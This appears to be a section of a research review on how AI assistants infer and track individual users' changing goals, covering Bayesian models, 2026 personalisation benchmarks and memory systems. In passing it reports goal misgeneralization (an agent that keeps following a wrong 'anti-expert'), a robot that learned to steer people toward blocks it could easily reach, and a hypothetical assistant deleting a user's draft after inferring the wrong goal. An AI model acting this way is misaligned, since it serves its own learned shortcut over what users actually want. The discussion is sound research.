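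The positive results meet this standard to different degrees. For the simulated travellers of Qiu and colleagues, the improvement over five rounds is itself good evidence of adaptation. Every kind of preference was equally common, so only the user's own choices could have raised accuracy that far. The 50 people in the study by Singh and colleagues never saw responses based on another person's choices, so their preference for the personalised ones could reflect better responses in general. Cai and colleagues removed parts of their method one at a time but did not swap users' histories. A swap would show whether any of the method's 0.7-point gain over the shared model came from knowing the user.

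The negative result comes from a single preprint that tested only one model on two tasks. Byrne and colleagues evolved a plain-language prompt, whereas the other studies here changed a network's weights, which gives the outer loop much more to adjust. The preprint's tests were also too imprecise to detect small gains. On news categories, the confidence interval for the difference between the evolved and hand-written prompts was about 11 points wide, so the test would have missed a benefit the size of the one on PRISM.

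### Does in-context adaptation leave anything to add?

A large language model has already trained on text by a vast number of people with different habits and tastes. In that sense, it has learned from many users before any meta-learning that treats each user as a task, and putting a new user's examples in its prompt makes use of that training. Explicit meta-learning is worthwhile only if it adapts to users better than this prompting does.

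Meta-learning has helped small models fit individual users. Singh and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters, and Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned models with between 7 and 9 billion. Without training, these models made poor use of a user's choices. Some larger models did better. In the flight game, the version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters gained two points over the rounds, while the version with 70 billion gained 13. The reasoning models that Filbry and colleagues tested were also much better than ordinary ones at updating their beliefs. The benefit of explicit training may therefore shrink as models improve, but Qiu and colleagues leave open whether larger models and reasoning models would gain from Bayesian teaching. All the models in these studies are well behind the leading ones of October 2026.

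Explicit meta-learning could remain useful even if the best models can adapt to users without it. Meta Reward Modeling stores two numbers per user, which a company could use to rank responses without sending a long history to a large model each time. A small model that runs on the user's phone might need this training even if a large one doesn't. Training with simulated users can also prepare a system for people with rare tastes, whom a model that relies on typical preferences would serve badly.

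None of these studies made the comparison needed to find out what meta-learning adds. Researchers would have to compare a current model with and without such training, giving both versions the same examples from real users and then examples from strangers.

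## What happens when the user's goal changes?

In the experiments described so far, the user's goal stayed the same, so an assistant could safely become more certain with every observation. That certainty is a handicap once the goal can change. Suppose a player in the fruit game has been collecting lemons and the assistant is 99.9% sure of this (odds of 999 to 1). As before, each move is four times as likely under the true goal. The player now switches to plums. Each step towards a plum divides the odds on lemons by four, so they are still about 4 to 1 after four steps, and the fifth step makes plums only barely the likelier goal. The assistant needs five steps towards lemons to get from even odds to 99.9%, so a ten-move round would be over before it caught up with the switch.

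The delay grows with how long the old goal lasted. An assistant that assumes a fixed goal in effect subtracts the number of steps towards one goal from the number towards the other. If it has seen twenty more steps towards lemons than towards plums, the player has to take more than twenty steps towards plums before the assistant rates plums as more likely.

### Allowing for change

The remedy is to add one step to the calculation. Let $h$ be the probability that the goal changes before any given move, and let $p$ be the probability of lemons after the last move. Before looking at the next move, the assistant allows for a change in either direction:

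$$q = (1-h)\,p + h\,(1-p).$$

It then applies Bayes' rule. If the player steps towards a plum, the new probability of lemons is

$$p' = \frac{0.2\,q}{0.2\,q + 0.8\,(1-q)},$$

and if the player steps towards a lemon, 0.2 and 0.8 change places. With $h = 0$ the added step does nothing. With $h = 0.1$ it pulls every estimate back towards one half, so that 99.9% becomes 89.9% before the player has moved at all.

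This puts a ceiling on the assistant's confidence. Each step towards a lemon raises the probability of lemons and each chance of a switch lowers it, and the two effects balance at about 96%. From there, two steps towards a plum are enough:

| Steps towards a plum in a row | Probability of lemons, goal assumed fixed | Probability of lemons, 10% chance of change per move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 96.4% |
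| 1 | 99.6% | 62.9% |
| 2 | 98.4% | 27.5% |
| 3 | 94.0% | 10.5% |
| 4 | 79.6% | 5.3% |
| 5 | 49.4% | 4.0% |

Allowing for change helps the assistant adapt faster but makes it easier to mislead. A player who still wants lemons steps towards a plum one time in five, perhaps to get around an obstacle. Two such steps in a row, which have a probability of 4%, are enough to mislead the assistant that allows for change. Misleading the other assistant takes five in a row, which has a probability of about 0.03%. No setting of $h$ avoids both slow adaptation and being misled by stray steps, because the first few moves after a real change look exactly like a run of stray steps.

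Answers can also go out of date when the user's goal changes. In the earlier example, a helper with five moves left was 80% sure the user wanted lemons, and using one move to ask a question raised its average score from 3 points to 4. If the goal has a 10% chance of changing before each move, the answer loses a fifth of its value with each later move. The helper then averages about 2.36 points if it asks and 2.02 if it doesn't, so asking gains only about a third of a point.

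### Learning how often goals change

A network can learn this rule without anyone programming it, because the counting argument for fixed goals also works if the simulated players switch goals during training. Suppose there are 1,000 episodes, half with each goal, and one player in ten switches goals before each new move. The first step is towards a lemon in 500 episodes, 400 with players who want lemons and 100 with players who want plums, as before. Then 40 of the 400 switch to plums and 10 of the 100 switch to lemons, which leaves 370 who want lemons and 130 who want plums. The next step is towards a lemon in 322 of the 500 episodes, or 64%, compared with 68% when goals are fixed. A network trained on these episodes learns to predict 64%, and for longer histories it learns whatever probabilities the switching rule implies. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, by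 Genewein and colleagues, extends memory-based meta-learning to sources that switch at points the network cannot observe.

The rate at which goals change in training becomes part of the network's prior, and that rate can be wrong for a real user. A network trained on a 1% chance of change per move could be at most 99.7% confident in a goal and would need three contrary steps to change its guess. With a player who switched every ten moves on average, its guess would be out of date for about three moves in every ten. A network trained on a 10% chance would react too readily to a player who switches once in a hundred moves. That player begins a run of two or more stray steps about three times in a hundred moves, so the network would react to at least three false changes for every real one.

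Designers could make some simulated users change goals more often than others. The network would then have to infer how often each user changes goals as well as what the user wants. But it can only learn this rate from the changes themselves, and a user who rarely changes goals provides few of them.

A wrong cause is harder to correct than a wrong rate. Players who switch at random moments teach a network that every moment is equally risky. People's preferences often change for a reason, such as a new job or an illness, and a network trained on random switches has had no opportunity to learn that news of a promotion matters. (The assistant's own behaviour can be a cause too, which a later section takes up.)

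### Six months with a simulated user

*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can infer a new preference from an event in the user's life. One of its simulated users runs a restaurant in Philadelphia. In September she looks for support after a breakup and responds well to comforting stories. By the end of November, after several events including a fire at the restaurant and a heritage award, she prefers step-by-step plans. In December she is nervous about a radio debate and asks for a confidence boost. The model has to pick the best of five replies. One tells a story, one sets out three steps for the next day, and the other three use different styles. All five suit the occasion, so the model needs to know her current preference to tell that the plan is right and the story is out of date.

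To produce these histories, a program first set each user's preferences and the events that changed them, and language models then wrote six months of conversation to match. The conversation about an event doesn't state the new preference, though later conversations may reveal it. The revised version of November 2026 has 4,245 questions and 360 simulated users, each with about 4,300 turns of conversation. In 59% of the questions, the preference has changed.

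The questions are hard by design. Five language models attempted each of 45,006 candidate questions without seeing the history, and the researchers kept only the questions that all five got wrong. This removes questions that a model could answer from the replies alone, but it also favours questions whose right answer looks unlikely, which is why ten of the 25 tested models scored below the 20% expected from guessing. When the researchers required only three of the five models to be wrong, average accuracy rose by 11.9 points. The scores therefore don't measure how often an assistant would fail a real user, and comparisons within the benchmark are more informative.

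The best of the 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% correctly, and the average was 26.3%. All 25 did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, but only by 2.7 points on average. Replies that followed the outdated preference made up 29.2% of wrong answers, compared with the 25% expected if mistakes were spread evenly over the four wrong replies.

Both effects are small compared with the general difficulty of the test, since the models averaged only 27.9% on preferences that had never changed. The share of wrong answers that matched the outdated preference also varied with the model that wrote the history. It was 38.2% for histories written by OpenAI's o3, but 25.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 24.6% for Gemini 3 Flash, which together supplied three-quarters of the questions. Those two lower figures are about what we would expect if wrong answers were spread evenly.

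A smaller experiment gives better evidence of a failure to infer change. For 200 questions about changed preferences, Li, Paranjape and colleagues removed everything from the history except the conversations that expressed the old preference, the one about the event and any that expressed the new preference. This cut the typical history to about 5,300 tokens (word fragments), from an average of around 163,000. They then added one sentence in which the user stated the change. Two recent models took this test:

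| What the model read | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Relevant conversations only | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| Relevant conversations and a sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |

Cutting the history did not help, so finding the right conversations was not the problem. Stating the change in preference raised accuracy by 22 points for one model and 11 for the other. A paraphrase that did not name the new preference worked nearly as well, so the models were not simply matching words.

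People can usually infer the new preference. Three annotators read the old preference and what the user said about the event, and a majority of them picked the intended new preference in 52 of 60 cases. Their results aren't directly comparable with the models' because they read much less and knew which preference was in question. On the 42 cases where all three agreed, Gemini 4 Argon answered 76.2% correctly from the full history and GPT-6 Astra 33.3%.

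The newest models in the 25-model comparison are Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon answered only subsets of the questions, and no later Claude model was tested. Gemini 4 Argon's 63.5% suggests that models can now beat the previous best of 52.8%, although the two figures come from different sets of questions.

### How often do people's preferences change?

Li, Paranjape and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks to set the rate of change for their simulated users. The participants completed seven surveys about two weeks apart, rating 52 everyday preferences, from spicy food to taking risks, on a seven-point scale. Each time, they also described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks and rated six preferences it might affect. At the next survey, they said whether the experience had happened and rated the same six preferences again.

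The researchers counted an event as changing a person's preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. Of 470 events with complete ratings, 17.5% met this definition (95% confidence interval 13.2% to 21.9%). This share depends heavily on the threshold, rising to 45.7% at two points and falling to 6.6% at four.

The figure describes what happened after the events but does not show that the events caused it. People's ratings vary somewhat from one occasion to the next even without an event, and the estimate leaves out planned events that fell through, which could have shown how large that variation is. The participants were also unusual, since nearly all were under 40 and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training. Still, few other datasets record the same people's everyday preferences before and after particular events.

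In these data, large changes followed only 17.5% of events, and even then, fewer than three of the six ratings moved that far on average. An assistant told only that a real user has a new job should therefore usually keep its old estimate, with less confidence. In the fruit game's terms, the event should raise $h$ to perhaps one in ten for the preferences it affects and leave it low for the rest. But more than half of the benchmark's questions concern preferences that did change, so a model tuned to score well on them could learn to predict change too often.

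### When the user reacts instead of explaining

Users also reveal a change by objecting to what the assistant does. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies interaction preferences, such as how much an assistant should explain and whether it should ask before acting. Its four simulated users, adapted from characters in two American television comedies, each use an assistant for 99 sessions over four simulated months. They do not state their preferences, but they react to the assistant's behaviour. Five times per user, something the assistant did has an unwelcome consequence, and the user wants one thing done differently from then on. For example, a user whose message went out too early might want to approve future messages before they are sent.

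A change counted only if the assistant chose the right setting both before and after it, so an assistant that always behaved the same way would score zero. Averaged over four language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, assistants without memory scored 11.2%. Three systems that search stored records for relevant passages scored between 10.8% and 15.0%. Of the assistants with memory, those that kept a running file of notes and read all of it each time did best, scoring 25.4%, or about five of the 20 changes. Assistants that were told the current preference scored 98.3%.

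The notes made assistants worse at following preferences that depend on the setting, such as wanting brief answers at work and detailed ones at home. Assistants with notes chose correctly in both settings only 14.4% of the time, compared with 21.8% for those without memory. One user asked in a personal session to take tasks one at a time. The assistant recorded this as a general rule and then applied it at work, where the user wanted related topics organised together. An assistant that does not record where a preference applies can mistake a move from home to work for a change of preference.

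*VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests assistants on practical tasks, such as ordering deliveries and booking travel, for users whose preferences change. Its 56 simulated users have more than 2,000 preferences in total. Some preferences appear, disappear or change between tasks, and the assistant has to notice this from conversations and records of browsing and orders, many of them irrelevant. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did best among models run without extended reasoning. When it read the full history, it completed 45.6% of tasks on average, but it succeeded in all four attempts on only 26.7%. Giving it a memory instead of the full history lowered the average to about 42%. These scores also depend on other skills the tasks require, including the use of 66 software tools, so they do not isolate the effect of changing preferences.

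*AdaptArena* (Shin, Lù and colleagues, 2026) measures how poorly assistants do even when the user's preferences never change. It gave web-browsing assistants 480 tasks on a shopping site, a forum and a map, along with records of how each simulated user had behaved there. The best assistant, which used Gemini 3 Pro, completed 15.6% of the tasks with these records, 7.7% without them, and 82.9% when told the relevant preference. Its score fell to 7.5% when the records came from a user with contradictory preferences. Most chatbot studies omit this control, which confirms that the small gain came from knowing the individual.

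The assistants acted in line with the user's preference in only 23% to 30% of tasks, even though people who watched a sample of the recorded sessions could identify the preference 86% of the time. Search was not the main obstacle, since it found a session showing the right kind of preference for 72% of tasks. An assistant that cannot reliably infer a stable preference will seldom detect a change in it.

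### Where memory systems lose the change

The systems that search stored records fail because they look for passages that resemble the current request. A conversation about a promotion does not resemble a request for help with a speech, even if the promotion is why the user now wants shorter answers. Better storage would not fix this. In *HorizonBench*, a standard keyword search retrieved the conversation about the relevant event for 18.5% of questions, while random selection would have retrieved it for 22.1%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 52.1% on changed preferences with the full history and 42.2% with the passages found by the keyword search.

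Li, Chen and colleagues found the same pattern with interaction preferences. In one case, a user had objected to a reminder that the assistant sent without being asked. All the memory systems had stored the objection, but one search returned the reminder without it, and the assistant then chose frequent reminders. Across the three search-based systems, an applicable preference reached the assistant in only 7 of the 334 decisions the researchers examined, compared with 60 of 111 with the running file of notes.

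Notes help only if the model that writes them detects the change. Li, Paranjape and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon to write notes on the relevant conversations and to record any preference that had changed and why. The models then answered from these notes with 21.5% and 42.0% accuracy, well below their scores when they answered from the conversations directly.

Another approach is to keep a record of the changes. *EvoArena* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that memory systems that hold only the latest state lose the reasons for an update and the conditions under which the old rule still applies. Its system, EvoMem, adds a log of each entry's content before and after an update, the reason for the change and the evidence supporting it. This improved average accuracy by 1.5 points across tests of changing preferences, software and computer workflows. The log could help an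 assistant return to an old preference when the user does, but the model still has to detect a change before logging it.

### Acting on a change it has been told about

Most of these results concern inferring that the user's goal has changed, which is a different skill from following a stated change. In the fruit game, an assistant that is told "plums now" only needs a policy that collects plums as readily as lemons, and doesn't need a posterior over the user's goals.

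Meta-learning can help with this too. The method in *One Model, Many Goals* (2026), called MERIDIAN, trains one language model to follow many different trade-offs between objectives, such as being cautious and being informative. A preference here is a list of weights that add up to one, and the model receives it as an input. Each list counts as a task. The inner loop trains a copy of the model on one list by itself, because updates for different preferences can interfere with each other and leave the model insensitive to the weights. The outer loop moves the shared parameters $w$ part of the way towards the adapted ones,

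$$w \leftarrow w + \epsilon\,(w_i' - w),$$

where $\epsilon$ is the size of the step. This update, known as Reptile, avoids the second derivatives of MAML. At the time of use, the parameters stay fixed and only the weights in the input change.

The method also replaces the weighted sum of objectives, which can make some compromises unreachable. Suppose one reply scores 1 for caution and 0 for information, another scores 0 and 1, and a third scores 0.4 on both. Whatever the weights, one of the extreme replies has a weighted sum of at least 0.5, so the compromise, with 0.4, is never chosen. The Tchebycheff rule instead picks the reply whose largest weighted shortfall from the ideal is smallest. With equal weights, the largest shortfall is 0.5 for each extreme reply and 0.3 for the compromise, so the rule picks the compromise. MERIDIAN uses a smoothed version of this rule that suits gradient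 training. *One Model, Many Goals* reports that the model covered the possible trade-offs more densely and did better on preferences it had not trained on.

This suits a user who can move a slider or a company that changes its rules. For anyone else, another system has to detect that the weights are out of date and supply new ones.

Knowing the new preference doesn't guarantee the right behaviour. GPT-6 Astra chose the wrong reply about half the time even after being told of the change. Li, Chen and colleagues found that assistants told the current preference nearly always chose the right setting but did not always carry it out. When the choice was correct, a judging model rated the behaviour satisfactory in 60% of cases for five of the 30 settings, including brief answers and hidden reasoning, and in 95% of cases for the other settings. For example, one assistant chose to hide its reasoning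 but then gave three reasons for its answer.

### Partners whose behaviour shifts

Research on teams of agents combines the two skills. *Learning to Collaborate with Unknown Agents in the Absence of Reward* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) first trains a team to act well for any reward function it receives as input, much as MERIDIAN does with preferences. The training partners are programs with randomly drawn rewards, which may favour staying safe or exploring, for example. When the team meets new partners, it infers their reward from their behaviour and feeds the estimate into its policy, with no further training.

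The inference compares the new partners' behaviour with a library of examples, each labelled with the reward that produced it. A reward is probable if agents with similar rewards behaved like the new partners in similar situations. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the team can reach the best policy if its estimate of the reward is right on average, whereas using the single most probable reward gives no such guarantee. In the fruit game, if the probability that the user wants lemons is 80%, the average makes a lemon worth 0.6, while the most probable reward makes it worth 1. But like a single draw of $z$, the average doesn't show how uncertain the estimate is, so it doesn't help the policy decide when to ask.

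In one test, the partners changed their behaviour every 20 epochs (rounds of play), and the team adapted within five to ten epochs, so it was still adapting for a quarter to a half of the time. The partners were all programs, and their rewards combined the same few components that the designers had used in training.

Parekh and Losey, in *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans*, worked with people. Their method, RILI, assumes that a person follows one strategy $z$ during an interaction and may change it before the next:

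$$z^{i+1} = f_p(z^i, \tau^i),$$

where $\tau^i$ is what happened in interaction $i$ and $f_p$ is the person's way of reacting. In a block-building task, the robot earns a reward when its tower matches the person's. Some people ignore the robot's choices, some copy them and some avoid them, and a person may go from copying to avoiding. The robot observes neither $z$ nor $f_p$. It learns to predict the next strategy from earlier interactions, so it can anticipate a change that follows a pattern, where the fruit-game assistant can only react after the player has switched.

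Parekh and Losey pre-trained the robot arm with a pool of simulated partners, and it adapted to each real person over 30 interactions. In a second study, people played a virtual game of tag against an agent that learned from scratch. Parekh and Losey report higher rewards than earlier methods achieved in both studies. They also derive a lower bound on how well the robot should do with new partners, but the bound holds only if those partners come from the same distribution as the ones it has met.

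The tower study comes closest to showing that practice with many simulated partners prepares a machine for real people who change. But the robot predicted which blocks a person would pick, not what the person wanted, and it received a reward that showed how well it had done. It also learned to steer people towards blocks it could easily reach, which may not have helped them.

No study described here shows that meta-training improves an assistant's tracking of real people's changing goals. The language models in the 2026 benchmarks were not specifically trained for this, and their users were simulated. Li, Paranjape and colleagues suggest using their generator to train models as well as test them, which would provide a task distribution full of users who change for a reason. Testing the result would require real users who talk to an assistant for months and report every few weeks what they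 currently prefer. The 160 people in the survey gave such reports, but had no accompanying conversations with an assistant.

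## When does the assistant infer the wrong goal?

An assistant can infer the wrong goal even when the user's goal never changes, and more evidence does not always correct the mistake. The goal may have been rare or absent in training, or the assistant may have a wrong model of how people act on their goals. It may also have learned a shortcut, a rule that gave good results in training but did not depend on what the user wanted.

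### Goals that were rare or missing in training

Suppose that only 1% of the players in training wanted plums and the rest wanted lemons. As before, each step is four times as likely under the true goal. When a new player wants plums, the assistant starts with odds of 1 to 99 on plums, and each step towards a plum multiplies those odds by four:

| Steps towards a plum | Odds on plums | Probability of plums |
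|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| 1 | 4 to 99 | 4% |
| 2 | 16 to 99 | 14% |
| 3 | 64 to 99 | 39% |
| 4 | 256 to 99 | 72% |

Plums become the more likely goal only once the player has taken four more steps towards plums than towards lemons. Because this player steps towards a lemon by mistake one time in five, building that lead takes nearly seven moves on average. The assistant would therefore collect the wrong fruit for most of a ten-move round.

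Even so, an ideal Bayesian assistant can recover from a very low prior. If one player in a million wanted plums, a lead of ten steps would be enough. But if no player in training wanted plums, the prior is zero and no amount of evidence can raise it.

A trained network may do worse than this, because rare goals have little effect on its training score. If 1% of players want plums, a helper that scores 5 with lemon players and −5 with plum players averages 4.9. Learning to serve the plum players could raise that average by at most 0.1, and they would appear in only one training episode out of a hundred.

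When the user's true goal is not on the assistant's list of possible goals, the assistant can become more confident in a wrong one. Suppose a player wants limes, which did not appear in training, and the limes lie closer to the lemons than to the plums, so that 60% of the player's steps lead towards a lemon and 40% towards a plum. After 50 moves, about 30 steps have led towards lemons and 20 towards plums. An assistant that began with even odds now favours lemons by about a million to one, because its posterior only compares the listed goals with each other. Neither goal fits these counts, since a lemon player would have taken about 40 steps towards lemons and a plum player about 10. A designer could program a check for this, but training doesn't reward a network for learning it if every user in training had a goal on the list.

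*Preserving Agency in Reinforcement Learning under Unknown, Evolving and Under-Represented Intentions* tested rare goals in its maze. A wall with two doors separates the "leader" from its goal, and there is one key. The helper sees an image of the maze with the goal hidden. During training, the goal usually lay in the top row of the area beyond the doors and seldom in the bottom row. The researchers then tested the helper on ten episodes with the same mix of goals and ten with the mix reversed:

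| Training | Mostly common goals | Mostly rare goals |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Unusual cases replayed more often | 4 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

To decide what to replay, the program compressed the goals into a short summary and measured how accurately it could reconstruct each one. Poorly reconstructed goals were unusual, so the program replayed them more often. But unusual goals may not be the ones the assistant fails on, and the program can't replay a goal that never came up.

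Ten episodes per condition is very few. Chance variation between episodes probably doesn't explain the rise from zero successes to seven, but it could easily explain the apparent drop on common goals, which is only two episodes. A helper with a true success rate of 25% would still fail all ten episodes in about one of every eighteen tests. The researchers tested only the best agent from each kind of training, so the results don't show how much training runs differ. They also don't show whether the failing helper misjudged the goal or had never learned to open the other door.

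In Bayesian terms, replaying rare cases changes the prior. If it raised the share of plum players in training from 1% to 20%, two steps towards a plum would be enough instead of four. But one stray step by a lemon player would then bring the assistant to even odds. Designers have to decide how much worse the assistant may serve most users in order to serve a few better, and the 2023 report itself asks whether help should follow the prevailing distribution of values or aim for equal treatment. (The extra weight that Cai and colleagues gave to hard-to-fit users had a similar purpose, and did little for the worst-served tenth.)

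The same report describes an attempt to test changing goals. The researchers expected a helper trained with a fixed goal to block a corridor, keeping the leader close to that goal. They thought moving the goal during training would discourage this. The helper mostly stood still, so the test was inconclusive. The researchers had not finished trying a different reward when they wrote the report. They mention meta-learning across environments only as future work.

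### Can behaviour alone reveal a goal?

Even when a person's goal is a common one, an assistant can infer the wrong goal if it misunderstands how people pursue it. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before it is due, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. An assistant that assumed people overvalue short-term pleasures might instead conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

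Watching the student for longer would not necessarily correct this. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split a person into a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$. The planner turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's skills, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy,

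$$\pi = p(R),$$

and has to work out both parts from it. Suppose that a player always collects lemons. The player may want lemons and be good at getting them, or may want plums and reliably do the opposite of what would get them. A player with no preference at all might collect lemons out of habit. All these explanations predict the same moves in every situation, so no further observation can separate them. For any policy and any reward function, there is some planner that connects the two.

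Scientists usually choose the simplest of the explanations that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and show that choosing the simplest does not help here. Reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner barely lengthens the program, so "wants plums and does the opposite" is about as simple as "wants lemons". The habit explanation is close to the shortest possible, because any explanation must include enough information to reproduce the behaviour and this one includes little else.

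They argue that a sensible account of a real person is much longer. For instance, it would have to specify why irrelevant numbers shift what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It would also have to settle what counts as a mistake, although cultures differ on this and individuals change their minds. They do not prove this part, and their results about simplicity hold only for programming languages that are "reasonable" in a sense they define.

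Whatever an assistant does, its shortfall is at least half of the worst possible under some reward function that behaviour alone can't rule out. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an assistant needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. They note that people regularly judge each other's goals and mistakes and often agree, so people must share such assumptions. The argument therefore doesn't show that inference is impossible, only that it can't rely on the user's behaviour alone.

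A recent proof applies this to a user who is still learning. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, consider a user who repeatedly chooses among options and learns from how well they turn out. The user perceives a good outcome as good with probability $u$ and a bad outcome as good with probability $v$. An option that succeeds with probability $\mu$ then appears to succeed with probability

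$$\nu = u\mu + v(1-\mu).$$

With $u = 0.3$ and $v = 0.8$, an option that succeeds 90% of the time seems to succeed 35% of the time, and one that succeeds 50% of the time seems to succeed 55% of the time. The user therefore comes to favour the worse option. An unbiased user whose options really succeeded 35% and 55% of the time would make choices with the same probabilities, so an assistant that sees only the choices can't distinguish the two users. This example needs an extreme bias, because whenever $u$ is larger than $v$, the options keep their order and the user's choices still show which is best.

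Confirmation bias is different because it depends on what the user already believes. In the model used by Biechy and colleagues, the more a user expects from an option, the more likely they are to see its failures as successes. Under certain conditions, such a user has some chance of choosing a worse option forever, so even a lifelong habit may not reflect a preference. An assistant could detect this bias by making the user's favourite option fail several times in a row and checking whether the user keeps choosing it, as only a biased user would. But this would mean giving the user bad results on purpose, and the assistant would need to know in advance what form the bias takes.

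Mistaken beliefs cause a similar problem. A player who heads for a far corner may want the lemons there, or may want plums and wrongly expect to find some. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that when people choose better actions more often than worse ones, the frequencies of their choices reveal only differences in the total value of actions. That value combines the reward with beliefs about what will happen next, so the same behaviour can fit either explanation. Beliefs are easier to infer when the reward is known, as it is for a server who earns 1 for winning a game and 0 otherwise.

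*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) assumes only that a person's choices approach the best ones over time. An observer can then infer the person's favourite action in each situation, but generally not how the other actions rank. An assistant needs that ranking whenever the favourite is unavailable.

### What can fill the gap?

The simplest reply is to add an assumption, for example that people are close to rational. Shah and colleagues tested how much this helps, using simulated demonstrators in small mazes. Some were short-sighted, gave in to nearby temptations, or were too confident or too cautious about the risk of slipping. A neural network played the part of the planner, and the researchers inferred rewards by adjusting them until the network reproduced the demonstrator's behaviour. They then measured how much of the possible reward an ideal planner would obtain by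 using the inferred rewards:

| How the system modelled the demonstrator | Share of possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed to be perfectly rational | 67.0% |
| Assumed to choose better actions more often | 79.7% |
| Learned from other tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned without known rewards, starting from a rational planner | 86.4% |
| Learned without known rewards or a rational start | 2.6% |

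The last two rows show how much the assumption contributes. Without a rational starting point, the system could explain the behaviour with almost any reward, but it was better at predicting what the demonstrators would do. For a perfectly rational demonstrator, it predicted 72.4% of actions correctly after the walls had moved, compared with 63.6% for the version with a rational start, yet the rewards it inferred were nearly useless. Most of the chatbot studies described earlier measure how well a model predicts users' choices, and this result suggests that such accuracy doesn't prove the model knows what users want.

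Shah and colleagues concluded that their network's imprecision outweighed the benefit of learning people's biases from data. When they replaced the network with an exact planner, they recovered 98.1% of the reward from a perfectly rational demonstrator. Their full results are more favourable to learning. The exact planner recovered only 71.9% on average across all twelve demonstrators, and 8.7% from a demonstrator that valued its options correctly but chose among them with some randomness. An exact method works better when its assumption about people is nearly right, but it can fail badly when it is not.

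Another approach is to collect several kinds of feedback. A demonstration shows that one route is at least as good as others from the same starting point, while a comparison can rank any two routes. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons therefore leave fewer possible reward functions than demonstrations or corrections do. But a comparison is also behaviour, and someone who always chose the clip they liked less would mislead the system completely. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) generally assumes that a demonstration is the best behaviour by the person's own standards, but the graduate student's month of work fell short of that. Combining kinds of feedback helps most when they go wrong in different ways. For example, the student planned badly but could still have said which of two finished schedules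 was better.

The remaining reply, learning people's biases across tasks, is the closest to meta-learning. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, skip the planner and train a network to go straight from behaviour to reward. Each training task pairs some recorded behaviour with the correct rewards for a sample of situations. One part of the network, $f$, summarises the behaviour $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_N$, and another, $g$, uses that summary to predict the reward in a situation $s$. Training minimises the average of

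$$\big(g(s, f(\tau_1, \dots, \tau_N)) - R(s)\big)^2.$$

The behaviour serves as the support set and the rewards as the query set. With enough data and a suitable network, the prediction approaches the average reward under the Bayesian posterior, for the same reason that a network trained on next moves approaches Bayesian predictions.

The network can infer a goal from behaviour that doesn't resemble the task. In one test, simulated robot arms only reached towards the place where an object should go, without picking the object up. The network inferred rewards from these gestures, and an arm trained on those rewards brought the object 82% of the way to its target, compared with 90% for an arm trained on the true rewards. Methods that imitate demonstrations made no progress. The network could also learn from arms that reached towards a systematically wrong place, as long as the error still identified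 the goal.

This ability depends on the new user behaving like the training users, and all the demonstrators in the experiments were programs. A network trained on arms that reach for the mirror image of their goal would presumably send the robot to the wrong side when a person pointed straight at the target. The method also needs many tasks whose goals are known. The main experiments used 1,280 tasks with 10,000 labelled situations each. On the object-moving task, with arms that circled around a wrong position, the result fell from 78% of the distance to 50% with only 80 tasks, and to 2% with 80 tasks and only 100 labels per task.

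Meta-learning can therefore learn how behaviour relates to goals if somebody provides training tasks in which the goal is known. Meta-inverse reinforcement learning, described earlier, does not learn this relationship by itself. Shah and colleagues suggested using meta-learning to learn a prior over planners, so that a system could start with a general idea of people's biases and then adapt it to one person, but they left this for future work.

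Meta-learning can't supply the normative assumption. If researchers give people a goal and record them pursuing it, as in the Minecraft sessions with a known house plan, they assume that the people tried to achieve it. With simulated users, the designer decides how someone with each goal behaves, and the network learns that decision. In a hand-written model, the assumption is a formula that others can criticise, but with a trained network it is implicit in the simulated users. Keurulainen and colleagues suggest that a helper like theirs could rearrange a website for each visitor, but they trained theirs on the assumption that users always take the shortest route, and website visitors browse, backtrack and click on the wrong thing.

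Training with more varied simulated users would reduce both this problem and the private habits that assistants develop with a single training partner, but the designer would still choose how those users vary. A wrong assumption can also make an assistant misread attempts to correct it, which a later section covers.

### Following instead of understanding

A network can also learn the wrong goal from correct rewards. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, study agents that remain competent in new situations but pursue a goal that matched the intended one only during training. Their main example is an adaptive agent much like an assistant. It has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes each episode, without being told the order. In training, an expert bot often visits the spheres in the right order, and sometimes disappears partway through. The agent learned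 to follow the expert, remember the order and continue alone.

The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it anyway and scored far worse than an agent moving at random. It could have discovered the mistake from its own rewards, but during training the expert was always right and the agent never earned a reward for checking. Like the lime in the fruit game, an unreliable partner was a possibility that training had left out, and negative rewards did not lead the agent to consider it.

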